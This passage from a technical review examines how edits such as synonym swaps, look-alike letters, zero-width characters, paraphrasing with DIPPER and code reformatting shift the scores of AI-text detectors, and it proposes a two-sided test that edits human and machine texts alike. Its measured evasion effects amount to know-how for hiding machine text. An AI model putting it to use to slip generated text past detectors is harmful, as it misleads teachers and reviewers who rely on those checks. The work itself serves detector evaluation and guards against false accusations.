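| Five rare words, one token each | 230 | 250 | 10.0 | 0.92 |
| Five rare words, split into three | 232 | 253 | 8.2 | 0.92 |

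The ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.92 and crosses the published threshold of 0.901 for the Falcon-7B models, so the verdict changes from machine to human. To bring the ratio back to 0.80, changes in context alone would have to raise the expected total by 37.5 nats. That is about 0.4 nats for each of the 95 unedited tokens, though only those after the first substitution can change. A change in context of that size would also affect the actual surprisal of those later tokens.

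The table also shows that splitting the new words into more tokens hardly affects the ratio. Both sums cover the same positions, so the number of tokens cancels in the ratio. With perplexity, the extra tokens diluted the effect of the rare words. Binoculars removes that dilution, so it is more sensitive to this edit.

Fast-DetectGPT has the same weakness. Bao and colleagues point out that, when a single model fills both roles, the numerator of their score is the log-likelihood plus the entropy of the model's predictions. A substitution changes the log-likelihood but not the entropy at that position. If the standard deviation for the example text is 16.7, its score drops from (250 − 200) / 16.7 = 3.0 to (250 − 230) / 16.7 = 1.2. A score of 3.0 was typical for machine text in the original experiments.

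This is consistent with what Hans and colleagues intended, because a substituted word is more surprising than its context would suggest, and the score counts that as a sign of human authorship. When Li and colleagues limited the influence of extreme tokens on Binoculars, they capped only the numerator.

### Look-alike letters and invisible characters

Some edits leave the page looking the same but change most of its tokens. A tokenizer has single tokens for common words and word parts, but it can only use them when the characters match exactly. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks like the Latin "a" but is a different character, so if it replaces the "a" in "table", the tokenizer has to build the word from smaller pieces. Zero-width spaces, which are invisible on the screen, have the same effect when placed between the letters.

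Cui and colleagues call this token shattering. In their tests, machine-written documents with look-alike letters averaged 489 tokens, compared with 327 after cleaning. Those with zero-width spaces averaged 506, compared with 279 after cleaning. Their detectors process at most 512 tokens per document, and both averages for edited text are close to this limit. If the counts were capped at 512, the real increase is larger, and the detector also processes less of the document than it would without the edit.

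Replacing a fairly small number of characters can be enough to make a detector miss machine text. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested a trained detector based on the language model RoBERTa. With 5% of the characters replaced, about 15 per text, it missed 13% of the machine texts it had previously caught. At 20%, or about 60 characters, it missed 41%, and replacing more made no further difference. Although a trained detector doesn't compute perplexity, it also takes tokens as input, and the fragments these replacements create are rare in its training data.

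Breaking text into smaller tokens may raise or lower its perplexity. Suppose someone inserts a zero-width space after each of the 450 letters in the example text, which turns it into 900 tokens. The single letters might have a surprisal of 1.2 nats each, and the zero-width spaces, which are easy to predict once the pattern is clear, perhaps 0.02 nats each. The total surprisal rises from 200 to 549 nats, but the mean per token falls from 2.0 to 0.61, so perplexity drops from 7.4 to 1.8. Averaging over bytes instead of tokens wouldn't prevent this, since each zero-width space adds three bytes in UTF-8.

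Shill and Nandi observed a drop of this kind when they inserted zero-width characters into human texts and scored them by log-likelihood. The share of texts flagged at the same threshold rose from 1% to 98%.

The effect of look-alike letters depends heavily on the scoring model. Shill and Nandi ran Fast-DetectGPT with three models, again at thresholds that flagged 1% of unedited human texts. After the letters were changed, the detector flagged 70% of human texts with GPT-2, 13% with GPT-2 XL and 1% with GPT-Neo. All three models use the same tokenizer and received identical tokens, so the difference must come from the probabilities each model gives to the fragments. We therefore can't predict the direction of the shift just from how a tokenizer splits a text.

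Zero-width spaces lowered Binoculars' detection rate in one study and raised it in another, probably because the studies used different thresholds. Cui and colleagues found that the share of machine texts caught fell from 75.5% to 2.0%. In Shill and Nandi's tests, it rose from 74% to 80%, and the share of human texts wrongly flagged rose to 62%. Cui and colleagues allowed only 0.1% of human texts to be flagged, which put their cut-off near 0.80, below the edited machine texts' average ratio of 0.85. Shill and Nandi allowed 1%, so their cut-off was looser. If the inserted characters pull the ratios of both human and machine texts towards 0.85, a strict detector will miss nearly all the texts and a looser one will flag most of them. In both cases, the score mainly measures the inserted characters. Look-alike letters moved the average ratio further, from 0.80 to 0.93, and the share of machine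 texts caught fell to 4.2%. Cleaning the text before scoring can undo much of this effect.

### Why short texts move further

A substitution that adds 6 nats to a text's total surprisal raises the mean per token by 6 / N, where N is the number of tokens. The increase is 0.6 nats in a text of 10 tokens, 0.03 in a text of 200 and 0.006 in a text of 1,000. One corrected word can therefore change a detector's classification of a short comment but will rarely matter in an essay.

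Short texts also have noisier scores even before any edit. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, assume that the variance of a mean token score is inversely proportional to the number of tokens, so its standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. For human passages scored by log-likelihood under GPT-2, they measured a standard deviation of 0.42 at 200 tokens and 1.37 at 10 tokens. The table compares these values with the shifts from the example.

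| Edit | Length | Shift in the mean | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, +6 nats | 10 tokens | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| One token, +6 nats | 200 tokens | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| One token in ten, +6 nats each | 10 tokens | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| One token in ten, +6 nats each | 200 tokens | 0.60 | 1.43 |

A single edit changes the mean more in a short text than in a long one, even relative to the noise. If an editor changes the same share of both texts, their means shift equally, but the shift is easier to distinguish from noise in the long text. Length therefore offers little protection against edits made throughout a document, such as consistent rewording or a new code style.

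Shortening a text changes its score and its risk of being falsely flagged as AI-written, even if the remaining words stay the same. If the average score of human texts doesn't depend on length, their scores spread out more as the texts get shorter, and more of them cross the threshold. According to Janga and Zhan's formula, a threshold that flags 1% of human texts at one length flags about 5% at half that length and 12% at a quarter.

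Binoculars roughly followed this pattern in their tests on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. They set the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate at 200 tokens, and it flagged 16.7% of human passages at 50 tokens and 29.4% at 10 tokens. Log-likelihood's false-positive rate instead fell to 1.0% at 10 tokens. Human passages of that length had a mean surprisal of 5.48 nats, compared with 3.46 at 200 tokens, presumably because most of their tokens have very little context. Both human and machine passages therefore looked less machine-like, and log-likelihood caught hardly any of the machine ones. Shill and Nandi, however, found Binoculars stable down to 50 words on their texts, so the size of the length effect seems to vary between collections.

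## How to test a detector against edits

An edit can raise or lower a score, depending on the new words, the scoring model and the length of the text, so operators have to measure the effect on their own detectors. Most published tests edit only the machine texts and check whether the detector still catches them. These tests leave out people who correct or reformat their own writing, and they can make a failing detector look as if it had improved. A two-sided test applies the same edit to human and machine texts, then compares the edited human texts with the edited machine texts.

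### The procedure

The test has six steps:

1. Collect human and machine texts of the same kinds and similar lengths.
2. Split the human texts at random into two halves. Score the first half and set the threshold so that the detector flags the target share of it, such as 1%.
3. Score the second half and the machine texts at this threshold. This gives the FPR and TPR for unedited text.
4. Apply the same edit to both classes, with the same tool and settings.
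5. Score the edited texts without changing the threshold.
6. Report the TPR on edited machine texts, the FPR on edited human texts and the AUROC between the two edited classes, each with a confidence interval and next to the value for unedited text.

In one run, Shill and Nandi tested Binoculars, which flags texts whose ratio is below a cut-off. They used half of their 1,440 human texts to set the cut-off at 0.869. Binoculars then flagged 6 of the 720 human texts in the other half (0.8%) and 531 of 720 machine texts (74%). After they inserted zero-width characters into all 1,440 human texts, it flagged 886 of them (62%). They could include both halves in this test because they had not used any edited texts to set the cut-off.

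The tester needs to be sure that people wrote the human texts. For this reason, *Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) uses only human texts from before 2021. If a language model does the editing, the tester also has to say whether a rewritten human text still counts as human. Shill and Nandi count it as human, so their false positive rate for paraphrased text includes texts whose wording came from a model.

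The test has to use the same threshold for original and edited texts because an operator can't tell which incoming texts someone has edited. A test that picks the best threshold again for each edit can't show that an edit raises the false positive rate.

It also helps to report how much the edit changed. One of Shill and Nandi's edits alters numbers, but 47% of the texts had no numbers it could alter. Another, which switches between British and American spelling, left 34% of the texts unchanged. An average over all texts understates the effect of such an edit on the texts it changes.

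Confidence intervals matter most for the FPR, because the estimate depends on very few flagged texts. Cui and colleagues report a one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which the true rate exceeds only if the sample happened to produce unusually few false positives. If a detector flags none of 1,000 human texts, the bound is 0.30%, and if it flags 8, the bound is 1.44%. By the same formula, a tester who sees no flags among 100 human texts can only rule out rates above about 3%. Setting the threshold also takes many texts. At a target FPR of 0.1%, only one of 1,000 human texts scores above the threshold. Cui and colleagues used 3,000 texts to set theirs.

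For the other results, a tester can use the bootstrap. Shill and Nandi drew 1,000 random samples with replacement from their texts, then reset the threshold and recalculated every rate for each sample. The spread of the results reflects uncertainty in both the threshold and the texts it is applied to. Cui and colleagues resampled whole source articles, which keeps different versions of the same article together.

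### Why editing only the machine texts misleads

Let S be the detector's score, with higher values for more machine-like text. H and M are the unedited human and machine texts, and H′ and M′ are the same texts after the edit. The usual test and the two-sided test differ in one term:

one-sided AUROC = AUROC( S(H), S(M′) )

two-sided AUROC = AUROC( S(H′), S(M′) )

If an edit adds the same amount to every score, it provides no information about authorship, and the two-sided AUROC, where both human and machine texts are edited, doesn't change. But the one-sided AUROC, where only the machine texts are edited, rises towards 1 as the amount grows, because the machine texts' scores move above those of the human texts. At a fixed threshold, the detector would eventually flag every edited human text as well.

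Shill and Nandi measure how far an edit moves each class in units of the original gap between the classes:

shift of class C = mean of ( S(edited text) − S(original text) ) / ( mean S(M) − mean S(H) )

The mean in the numerator runs over all texts in the class. A shift of +1 moves the average human text to the original machine average. After the edit, the gap between the classes is 1 + (machine shift) − (human shift) in the same units. In their example, zero-width characters moved human texts by +2.3 and machine texts by +1.4. The remaining gap is 1 + 1.4 − 2.3 = 0.1, so the edit removed nine tenths of the separation, even though both classes look far more machine-like than before. The formula is only useful if the detector separates the unedited classes reasonably well. If the original gap is close to zero, the shifts become huge, and if human texts are the more predictable class, the shifts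 change sign.

The next table shows how zero-width characters affected five of the detectors on texts from the RAID benchmark. The last two columns use thresholds that flag 1% of unedited human texts.

| Detector | AUROC, no edit | AUROC, one-sided | AUROC, two-sided | Edited machine texts flagged | Edited human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.752 | 0.996 | 0.576 | 95% | 98% |
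| Log-rank | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 79% | 81% |
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 80% | 62% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 6% | 2% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |

Editing only the machine texts makes log-likelihood look almost perfect, raising its AUROC from 0.752 to 0.996 and its TPR from 21% to 95%. When the human texts are edited too, the AUROC is 0.576, not far above chance, and the detector flags human texts slightly more often than machine texts. The 95% interval for the 98% figure is 87% to 100%.

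According to Shill and Nandi, the original design of DetectRL, another benchmark, compares edited human texts with unedited machine texts, the reverse of the usual mistake. They also report that it sets a new threshold for every condition. An edit that makes all texts look more human would seem to help the detector in that comparison.

### Nine detectors on two benchmarks

Shill and Nandi ran the two-sided test on 1,440 human and 720 machine texts from each of two benchmarks, RAID and DetectRL. RAID covers eight kinds of text: abstracts, books, news, poetry, recipes, Reddit posts, reviews and Wikipedia articles. Its machine texts come from eleven generators with several decoding settings, which determine how a generator picks each token from its probabilities. RAID also includes eleven edits, such as misspellings, extra spaces, synonyms and paraphrase. DetectRL covers academic writing, news,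 stories and reviews, with GPT-3.5-turbo, PaLM-2, Claude-instant and Llama-2-70b as generators. It has six edits, including back-translation and polishing by a language model, and Shill and Nandi added zero-width characters as a seventh.

They found a labelling error in some of DetectRL's ready-made datasets. In one evaluation set, 336 of the 1,008 records labelled as human contained machine text. A threshold set to flag 1% of those 1,008 records would be much too strict, because many of the highest scores would belong to machine texts. They avoided the problem by sampling from the source records and checking that each human text matched its source.

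The nine detectors were Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT with three scoring models, log-likelihood, log-rank, RADAR, a RoBERTa classifier trained on ChatGPT answers, and Lastde, which treats the token probabilities as a time series. Pairing each detector with eleven edits on RAID and seven on DetectRL gives 162 pairs.

| | RAID | DetectRL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector-edit pairs | 99 | 63 | 162 |
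| One-sided AUROC gains | 22 | 17 | 39 |
| Significant one-sided gains | 18 | 13 | 31 |
| Significant two-sided gains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Significant two-sided losses | 39 | 54 | 93 |

None of the 39 one-sided gains was still a significant gain once both classes had the edit. Chance can't explain the one-sided gains, because if no edit had any effect, 95% intervals would produce about four false gains among 162 pairs, and there were 31. Poorly set thresholds are an unlikely cause of the false flags, since before any edit they flagged 1.1% of the held-out human texts on RAID and 0.9% on DetectRL across the nine detectors.

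The zero-width result was even worse on DetectRL, where log-likelihood and log-rank flagged all 1,440 edited human texts. Losses were also more common on DetectRL, probably because most of its edits change many words or characters, while several of RAID's edits change about 1% of the words or fewer.

Cui and colleagues tested human texts separately. They applied RAID's eleven edits to the same 1,000 human texts and kept the thresholds they had set for a 0.1% false positive rate (FPR). Zero-width characters raised the upper bound on Binoculars' FPR above 1%, and paraphrasing did the same for every detector they show.

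Both benchmarks date from 2024 and use old generators, so their TPRs are weak evidence of how well detectors catch text from current models. The results for edited human texts depend less on the generators' age, because the human texts and the scoring models don't change when a new generator appears.

### How AUROC can rise while detection falls

In the zero-width table, RADAR's one-sided AUROC rises from 0.87 to 0.96, while its TPR falls from 24% to zero. Both can happen because only the TPR depends on the threshold. Suppose every edited machine text scored higher than exactly 96% of the unedited human texts. The AUROC would be 0.96, but no edited text would pass a threshold that only 1% of human texts exceed, so the TPR would be zero.

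An edit can raise AUROC but lower TPR when it makes machine scores more uniform. It raises the scores of machine texts that used to look human, which improves the ranking of many human-machine pairs, but lowers the scores of the most obvious machine texts below the threshold. Paraphrasing did something similar to Binoculars on RAID, where the one-sided AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935 and the TPR fell from 74% to 68%.

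AUROC can also be written as the average TPR over all possible FPRs from 0 to 100%. As Ayoobi and colleagues point out, this gives equal weight to error rates that no one would accept in practice. Only 5% of the average comes from FPRs below 5%. They propose a weighted version in which the weight falls exponentially with the FPR and reaches half its initial value at an FPR of 5%:

weighted AUROC = Σ w(FPR) × TPR(FPR) / Σ w(FPR), with w(FPR) = exp( −20 × ln 2 × FPR )

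The sums run over finely spaced FPRs, which puts half of the total weight below 5%. This summary is better for comparing detectors, but it still has no fixed threshold. Ayoobi and colleagues combine it with a measure of how much the FPR varies between conditions. For that measure, they choose the best threshold separately in each condition. Operators cannot use either number to work out how many edited human texts their current threshold would flag.

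### Generator, length and scoring model

The choice of generator can matter more than the edit, so a result for an edit is hard to interpret without knowing what else was in the test. On unedited RAID texts, Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 for ChatGPT and 0.430 for MPT, an older open model, when MPT sampled its tokens at random from its probabilities. This difference of 0.570 is about three times the largest drop that any edit caused for Binoculars on RAID, which was 0.181 from replacing words with synonyms. For log-likelihood, the AUROC ranged from 0.978 to 0.334.

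Shill and Nandi found that the gap between generators was larger than the effect of the worst edit for eight of the nine detectors. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the generator's role because it sets the best of 22 combinations of generator and decoding setting against the worst. The 720 machine texts include only about 33 for each combination, and samples that small can produce extreme values by chance. Still, every detector did best on a generator that always picked its most probable token and worst on one that sampled. A test that uses only chat models, or only one decoding setting, can therefore miss cases in which a detector fails on unedited text.

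Shortening a text is an edit like any other, so the tester has to apply it to both human and machine texts. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's TPR fell from 72% to 32%, while its FPR stayed at 1%. RADAR's TPR rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts. An operator who screens short answers would therefore miss many machine texts with Fast-DetectGPT and falsely accuse many human writers with RADAR.

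Whether a detector works at all can depend on its scoring model. When Cui and colleagues replaced the Falcon-7B models with Gemma-4-12B, the detection rate fell from 60.3% to 0.2% for Fast-DetectGPT and from 41.3% to 0.7% for Binoculars. A badly set threshold doesn't explain the drop for Binoculars, which wrongly flagged almost as many human texts with the Gemma pair (6) as with the Falcon pair (7).

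A scoring model that is more accurate on unedited text can still wrongly flag more human texts after they are edited. Shill and Nandi ran Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo and with the Falcon-7B pair. Falcon had the higher AUROC on unedited RAID texts, 0.854 against 0.828. When zero-width characters were added, Falcon flagged 99.9% of human texts, while GPT-Neo flagged 2%. A tester who changes the scoring model therefore has to repeat the whole test, including on human texts.

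An overall FPR can hide problems with one kind of writing. In tests by Cui and colleagues, Fast-DetectGPT falsely flagged 21 texts, or 0.28% overall, but eight of those were among the 1,000 poems and none were among the 1,000 Wikipedia articles. Reporting the FPR for each kind of text takes no extra work, but each group needs enough texts for a useful bound on its FPR.

### Testing on code

The same six steps work for code, with a few additions. Human-written files should date from before coding assistants were common, and files from one repository should stay on the same side of every split, because they often share style and copied code. Xu and colleagues split their data by repository and checked false positives on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022.

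A program such as a formatter or a renaming script can make most code edits, so the tester can easily edit human-written and AI-generated files in the same way. Each edited file should still compile and pass its tests. If one doesn't, the tester should remove both it and the original so that the edited and unedited sets contain the same files. A formatter doesn't change a file that already follows its style, so the tester should report the share of files changed in each class.

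Differences between human and AI files that come from how the dataset was put together can also distort the results. If only the human files have licence headers, for example, deleting comments removes a clue that has little to do with how people write code. The AUROC may then fall for a reason that would not apply to the operator's own files.

In tests on code, programming languages replace kinds of text as the categories to compare. At a single threshold with a target false positive rate of 1%, the trained likelihood-ratio detector of Xu and colleagues flagged 0.28% of the old Java files and 1.42% of the PHP files. If most of the files used to set the threshold are in one language, people who write in other languages may face a higher risk of a false flag.

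A report needs separate error rates for human and machine code, because accuracy can hide a detector that gives the same verdict every time. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested detectors on 18 programming problems, each with one human solution and one solution from each of seven generators. Two dedicated code detectors had an accuracy of 0.50 for every generator, the same as guessing, because they labelled almost everything as AI-generated. Their FPR was close to 100%. The sample is too small to set a 1% threshold, and a threshold carried over from other code could have caused this failure. It is also unclear which program was run under the name DetectCodeGPT, because the paper's reference leads to a different perplexity detector.

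No published study appears to have run the full two-sided test on code with a perplexity-based detector. Xu and colleagues came closest when they removed nearly all formatting from their test files and scored them again with their trained detector. The average AUROC fell from 0.838 to 0.802. They don't report the FPR on the reformatted human files or the TPR at a fixed threshold, and the TPR may have fallen much more than the AUROC. When they left comments out of the score in another experiment, the AUROC fell by the same amount, but the TPR at 1% FPR dropped from 47.1% to 21.4%. The formatting edit also deletes indentation, which breaks Python programs, so it is a control for layout rather than an example of ordinary reformatting.

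In *ChatGPT Code Detection*, Oedingen, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024) ran the same formatter over human Python code and code from GPT-3.5, and their trained classifiers became only slightly less accurate. The test edits both classes, as required, but accuracy combines the false positive and false negative rates, and the classifiers don't threshold a perplexity score.

Some code edits can't be used in a two-sided test because they depend on knowing who wrote the file. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) uses a tool that looks up how often people use each of two equivalent structures in a language, then rewrites a machine-written file to match those frequencies. This is a reasonable way to imitate someone trying to evade detection. A formatter or renaming script, by contrast, doesn't use any information about who wrote the file.

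## What paraphrasing, synonyms and polishing do to scores for prose

The belief that one paraphrase is enough to hide machine text goes back to an experiment by Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They built DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter language model that rewrites whole paragraphs. They trained it on matching paragraphs from different English translations of the same novels, treating each pair as paraphrases. Users can set how many words DIPPER changes and how much it reorders the content.

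Three generators continued passages from Wikipedia, and DIPPER paraphrased each 300-token continuation once. The table shows the share of machine texts from two of the generators that DetectGPT caught at thresholds that flagged 1% of the human texts.

| DIPPER setting | GPT2-XL texts caught | OPT-13B texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| No paraphrase | 70.3% | 14.3% |
| About 20% of words changed | 28.7% | 3.3% |
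| About 40% | 15.4% | 1.2% |
| About 60% | 8.7% | 0.8% |
| About 60%, with reordering | 4.6% | 0.3% |

Krishna and colleagues' abstract reports DetectGPT's fall from 70.3% to 4.6%, a result from the oldest generator and the strongest paraphrasing setting. DetectGPT was already weak on OPT-13B before any paraphrasing. On texts from the third generator, GPT-3.5, it caught nothing at a 1% FPR, so DIPPER could not lower its detection rate further. DetectGPT is also easy to evade by paraphrasing, because it relies on a drop in probability when a text is reworded, and a paraphrase has already caused much of that drop.

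Krishna and colleagues paraphrased only the machine texts. They argued from the result that detectors should search a provider's stored outputs instead of relying on statistics of the text.

### The same paraphraser in 2026

The two-sided test by Shill and Nandi included DIPPER paraphrases of the RAID texts. The thresholds again flag 1% of unedited human texts.

| Detector | AUROC, no edit | AUROC, machine texts paraphrased | AUROC, both paraphrased | TPR, no edit | TPR, paraphrased | Paraphrased human texts flagged |
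|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 74% | 68% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 69% | 59% | 20% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 58% | 53% | 15% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 38% | 26% | 7% |
| Lastde | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 41% | 18% | 1% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Log-rank | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 23% | 7% | 0% |
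| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 24% | 21% | 3% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 23% | 19% | 7% |

When only the machine texts are paraphrased, AUROC rises for five of the nine detectors, but all nine catch fewer machine texts at the fixed threshold. Binoculars loses about 6 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 12.9), which is small compared with DetectGPT's steep drop in 2023. But log-likelihood, log-rank and Lastde lose more than half of their detections, so a single pass through DIPPER still hides a lot of machine text from anyone using one of them.

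Paraphrasing makes Binoculars flag more human-written texts. Suppose it checks 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts. If they are unedited, it flags about 10 of the human texts and 740 of the machine texts, so nearly 99% of its flags are correct. If all 2,000 are first run through DIPPER, it flags about 140 and 680, and only 83% of its flags are correct, provided that a paraphrased human text still counts as human.

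### The paraphraser's own traces

A paraphraser is a language model and chooses words much as other generators do, so its output can look machine-written even when a person wrote the original. Shill and Nandi found that the paraphraser DIPPER shifted human texts towards the machine side and made the scores of machine texts more uniform. Paraphrasing overwrites some of the evidence of who wrote the original, which is also why paraphrasing every text before scoring it failed as a defence in their tests.

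These traces don't appear in every score. Log-likelihood and one version of Fast-DetectGPT both used GPT-Neo, so they worked from the same probabilities, but Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20% of the paraphrased human texts and log-likelihood practically none. This is probably because DIPPER, which learned from literary translations, writes prose that isn't especially predictable in absolute terms but is more predictable than the context would suggest. Only a score that uses an expected surprisal can detect this.

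Krishna and colleagues had seen an early sign of such traces when one of their detectors, RankGen, caught 13.5% of the GPT2-XL texts before paraphrasing and 28.5% after paraphrasing at the strongest setting. They put this down to the paraphrases being worse continuations of the prompt, since RankGen is trained to recognise good continuations. By their account, the trace came from lost coherence rather than predictable wording.

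Different paraphrasers can have opposite effects on the same detector. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) used DIPPER and GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase Reddit comments generated by three small chat models. DIPPER raised the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.79 to 0.83 and that of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.71 to 0.81. GPT-4o-mini lowered the same starting values to 0.68 and 0.59. The comments, detectors and human comparison texts were the same, so the difference comes from the paraphraser. A result obtained with DIPPER alone therefore does not reliably predict what happens when a student pastes an essay into a chat model.

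Translating a text into another language and back also rewords it by machine. When Shill and Nandi did this to only the machine texts in the DetectRL benchmark, the AUROC of the trained detector RADAR rose from 0.921 to 0.956. When they translated the human texts too, the AUROC was 0.554, and RADAR flagged 37% of the human texts. Someone who drafts in one language and submits a machine translation could face a similar risk of being flagged, although the test covered only round trips that started from English.

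### Synonym substitution

Synonym substitution replaces about a fifth of the words in the RAID texts and leaves the sentence structure unchanged. It preserves meaning slightly better than DIPPER (0.92 against 0.87 on an automatic measure of sentence similarity), but it damages most likelihood scores much more. The next table again gives shifts in units of the original gap between human and machine scores, with negative values towards the human side.

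| Detector | TPR, no edit | TPR, synonyms | Shift of machine texts | Shift of human texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 30% | −0.74 | −0.30 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 69% | 22% | −1.01 | −0.68 |
| Lastde | 41% | 9% | −0.78 | −0.38 |
| Log-likelihood | 21% | 9% | −0.93 | −0.77 |
| RADAR | 24% | 16% | −0.09 | +0.01 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 17% | −0.14 | −0.05 |

A synonym swapped into a sentence tends to be surprising because the sentence was written around a different word, whereas a paraphraser chooses each new word to fit the words around it. With Binoculars and Lastde, scores for machine text shift more than twice as much as scores for human text, but with log-likelihood the two shifts are fairly close in size.

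The AUROC for log-likelihood falls from 0.75 to 0.51 when words are replaced with synonyms only in the machine texts, but it is 0.73 when both classes are edited. With both edited, most of the order between human and machine texts survives, and the detections disappear because nearly all the scores have moved away from the threshold. An operator who knew that every incoming text had gone through the same substitution could set a new threshold and get back to roughly the original performance, but in practice nobody knows this. The AUROC for Binoculars falls from 0.85 to 0.80 when both classes are edited.

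The trained detectors' AUROC barely changes, by 0.008 for RADAR and 0.028 for the RoBERTa classifier. Shill and Nandi attribute this to the detectors' reliance on word choice and style rather than token probabilities. At the strict threshold, however, RADAR loses a third of its detections. Binoculars loses three fifths but still catches 30% of the edited machine texts, almost twice RADAR's share.

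In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu ran a different test of a trained detector. They used a language model to propose replacement words and kept whichever one lowered the score most. For 49 of 50 machine texts, no single replacement made a worthwhile difference. This kind of detector seems to use evidence spread across the whole text.

The seven zero-shot detectors were set to flag 1% of the human texts before synonym substitution, and none flagged more than 0.3% after it. A writer who varies their vocabulary with a thesaurus is therefore slightly less likely to be falsely accused of using AI.

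Shill and Nandi tested only one replacement rate, every fifth word, and few people replace that many. If the new words are as surprising as those in the test, changing 5% of a text would shift its log-likelihood by about a quarter of the amount in the table.

### Paraphrasing several times

Paraphrasing a text repeatedly might remove the signal that remains after one pass. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) made this argument early on. In its experiments, feeding each paraphrase back into a neural paraphraser caused a range of detectors to miss more of the machine text, but it also made the writing slightly worse.

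*PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) tested the idea on more than 16,000 short texts, mostly single sentences. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed each human sentence from its first fifth and a few keywords. DIPPER, Gemini and a small Llama model then paraphrased the completions up to three times.

| Detector | AUROC, human against machine | AUROC, human against machine after three passes | AUROC, human and machine after one pass each |
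|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.579 | 0.428 | about 0.50 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.665 | 0.568 | 0.504 |
| RADAR | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.633 |

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT barely worked on these sentences even before paraphrasing. At a 1% false positive rate, Binoculars detected 2.9% of the machine texts before paraphrasing and 0.9% after three passes. Scores for single sentences are so noisy that the experiment provides little evidence about how repeated paraphrasing affects an essay's score.

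RADAR seems unaffected by three paraphrasing passes when only the AI sentences are paraphrased. When a model paraphrases both the human and AI sentences once, as in the last column, RADAR's AUROC drops to 0.633. It had partly been detecting whether a language model was involved at any stage, and it is much worse at identifying whether a human or a model wrote the original sentence.

None of the detectors could distinguish one pass from three, with AUROCs between 0.486 and 0.511. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests why later passes may add little. When a model repeatedly paraphrases its own output, each new version soon becomes highly predictable from the previous one, and the wording settles into a cycle of similar phrasings. The perplexity that falls in those experiments is conditional on the previous version. A detector has only the final text, so its perplexity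 score need not fall. Zha and colleagues report the lowest GPT-2 XL perplexity, 78, for the unparaphrased machine sentences, and values of up to 109 for human and repeatedly paraphrased ones.

Repeated paraphrasing also gradually shifts a text's meaning, so it is a doubtful example of a meaning-preserving edit. In a side experiment on 100 human texts, the distance between numerical representations of the original's meaning and the paraphrase's meaning grew from 0.064 after one pass to 0.099 after three and 0.134 after ten.

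In October 2026, Creanga and Dinu reported that rewriting often strengthens the signal of machine authorship. They asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to make machine texts sound more human, in three rounds, and scored the results with a RoBERTa classifier, which still flagged 95% of them. The rewriting strengthened the signal from verb diversity, the number of different verbs divided by the total number of verbs. Verb diversity rose from 0.77 to 0.92, while human texts averaged 0.57.

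The claim is weaker than it sounds. The detector's mean score fell from 0.9999 to 0.949, and it missed 5% of the rewritten texts, having missed none before rewriting. The rewritten texts had only 18 verbs on average, compared with 50 in the machine texts. A text with fewer verbs repeats fewer of them, so part of the rise in diversity probably comes from length. At the threshold used, the detector also flagged 76.3% of formal human texts, and at a threshold that flagged none of them, it caught only 1.2% of machine texts. The 95% detection rate shows that most rewritten texts stayed in a score range that already included most academic writing.

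*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* provides little useful evidence about likelihood scores. Binoculars reached an AUROC of only 0.217 on unedited text. The sign of the score may have been reversed, because low Binoculars values indicate machine text and machine texts in a sample of the same data had lower perplexity than human texts.

### Why the studies disagree

Put side by side, the results range from near-total evasion to better detection after the edit.

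| Source | Paraphraser | Passes | Detector | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | DIPPER, strongest setting | 1 | DetectGPT | TPR at 1% FPR | 70.3% | 4.6% |
| Shill and Nandi | DIPPER | 1 | Binoculars | TPR at 1% FPR | 74% | 68% |
| Shill and Nandi | DIPPER | 1 | Binoculars | AUROC | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Rivera Soto and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | Binoculars | AUROC | 0.79 | 0.68 |
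| Zha and colleagues | three models | 3 | Binoculars | AUROC | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 3 | RoBERTa classifier | share flagged | 100% | 95% |

The choice of paraphraser explains the most about how scores change, because switching paraphrasers alone can reverse the direction of the change. The strength setting also matters. In the 2023 experiment, DetectGPT caught six times as many GPT2-XL texts after DIPPER's mildest rewrite as after its strongest, so "paraphrased with DIPPER" doesn't fully describe an edit without the strength setting.

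Some of the apparent contradictions come from using different measures. Shill and Nandi's two rows describe the same texts, but one shows an increase and the other a decrease.

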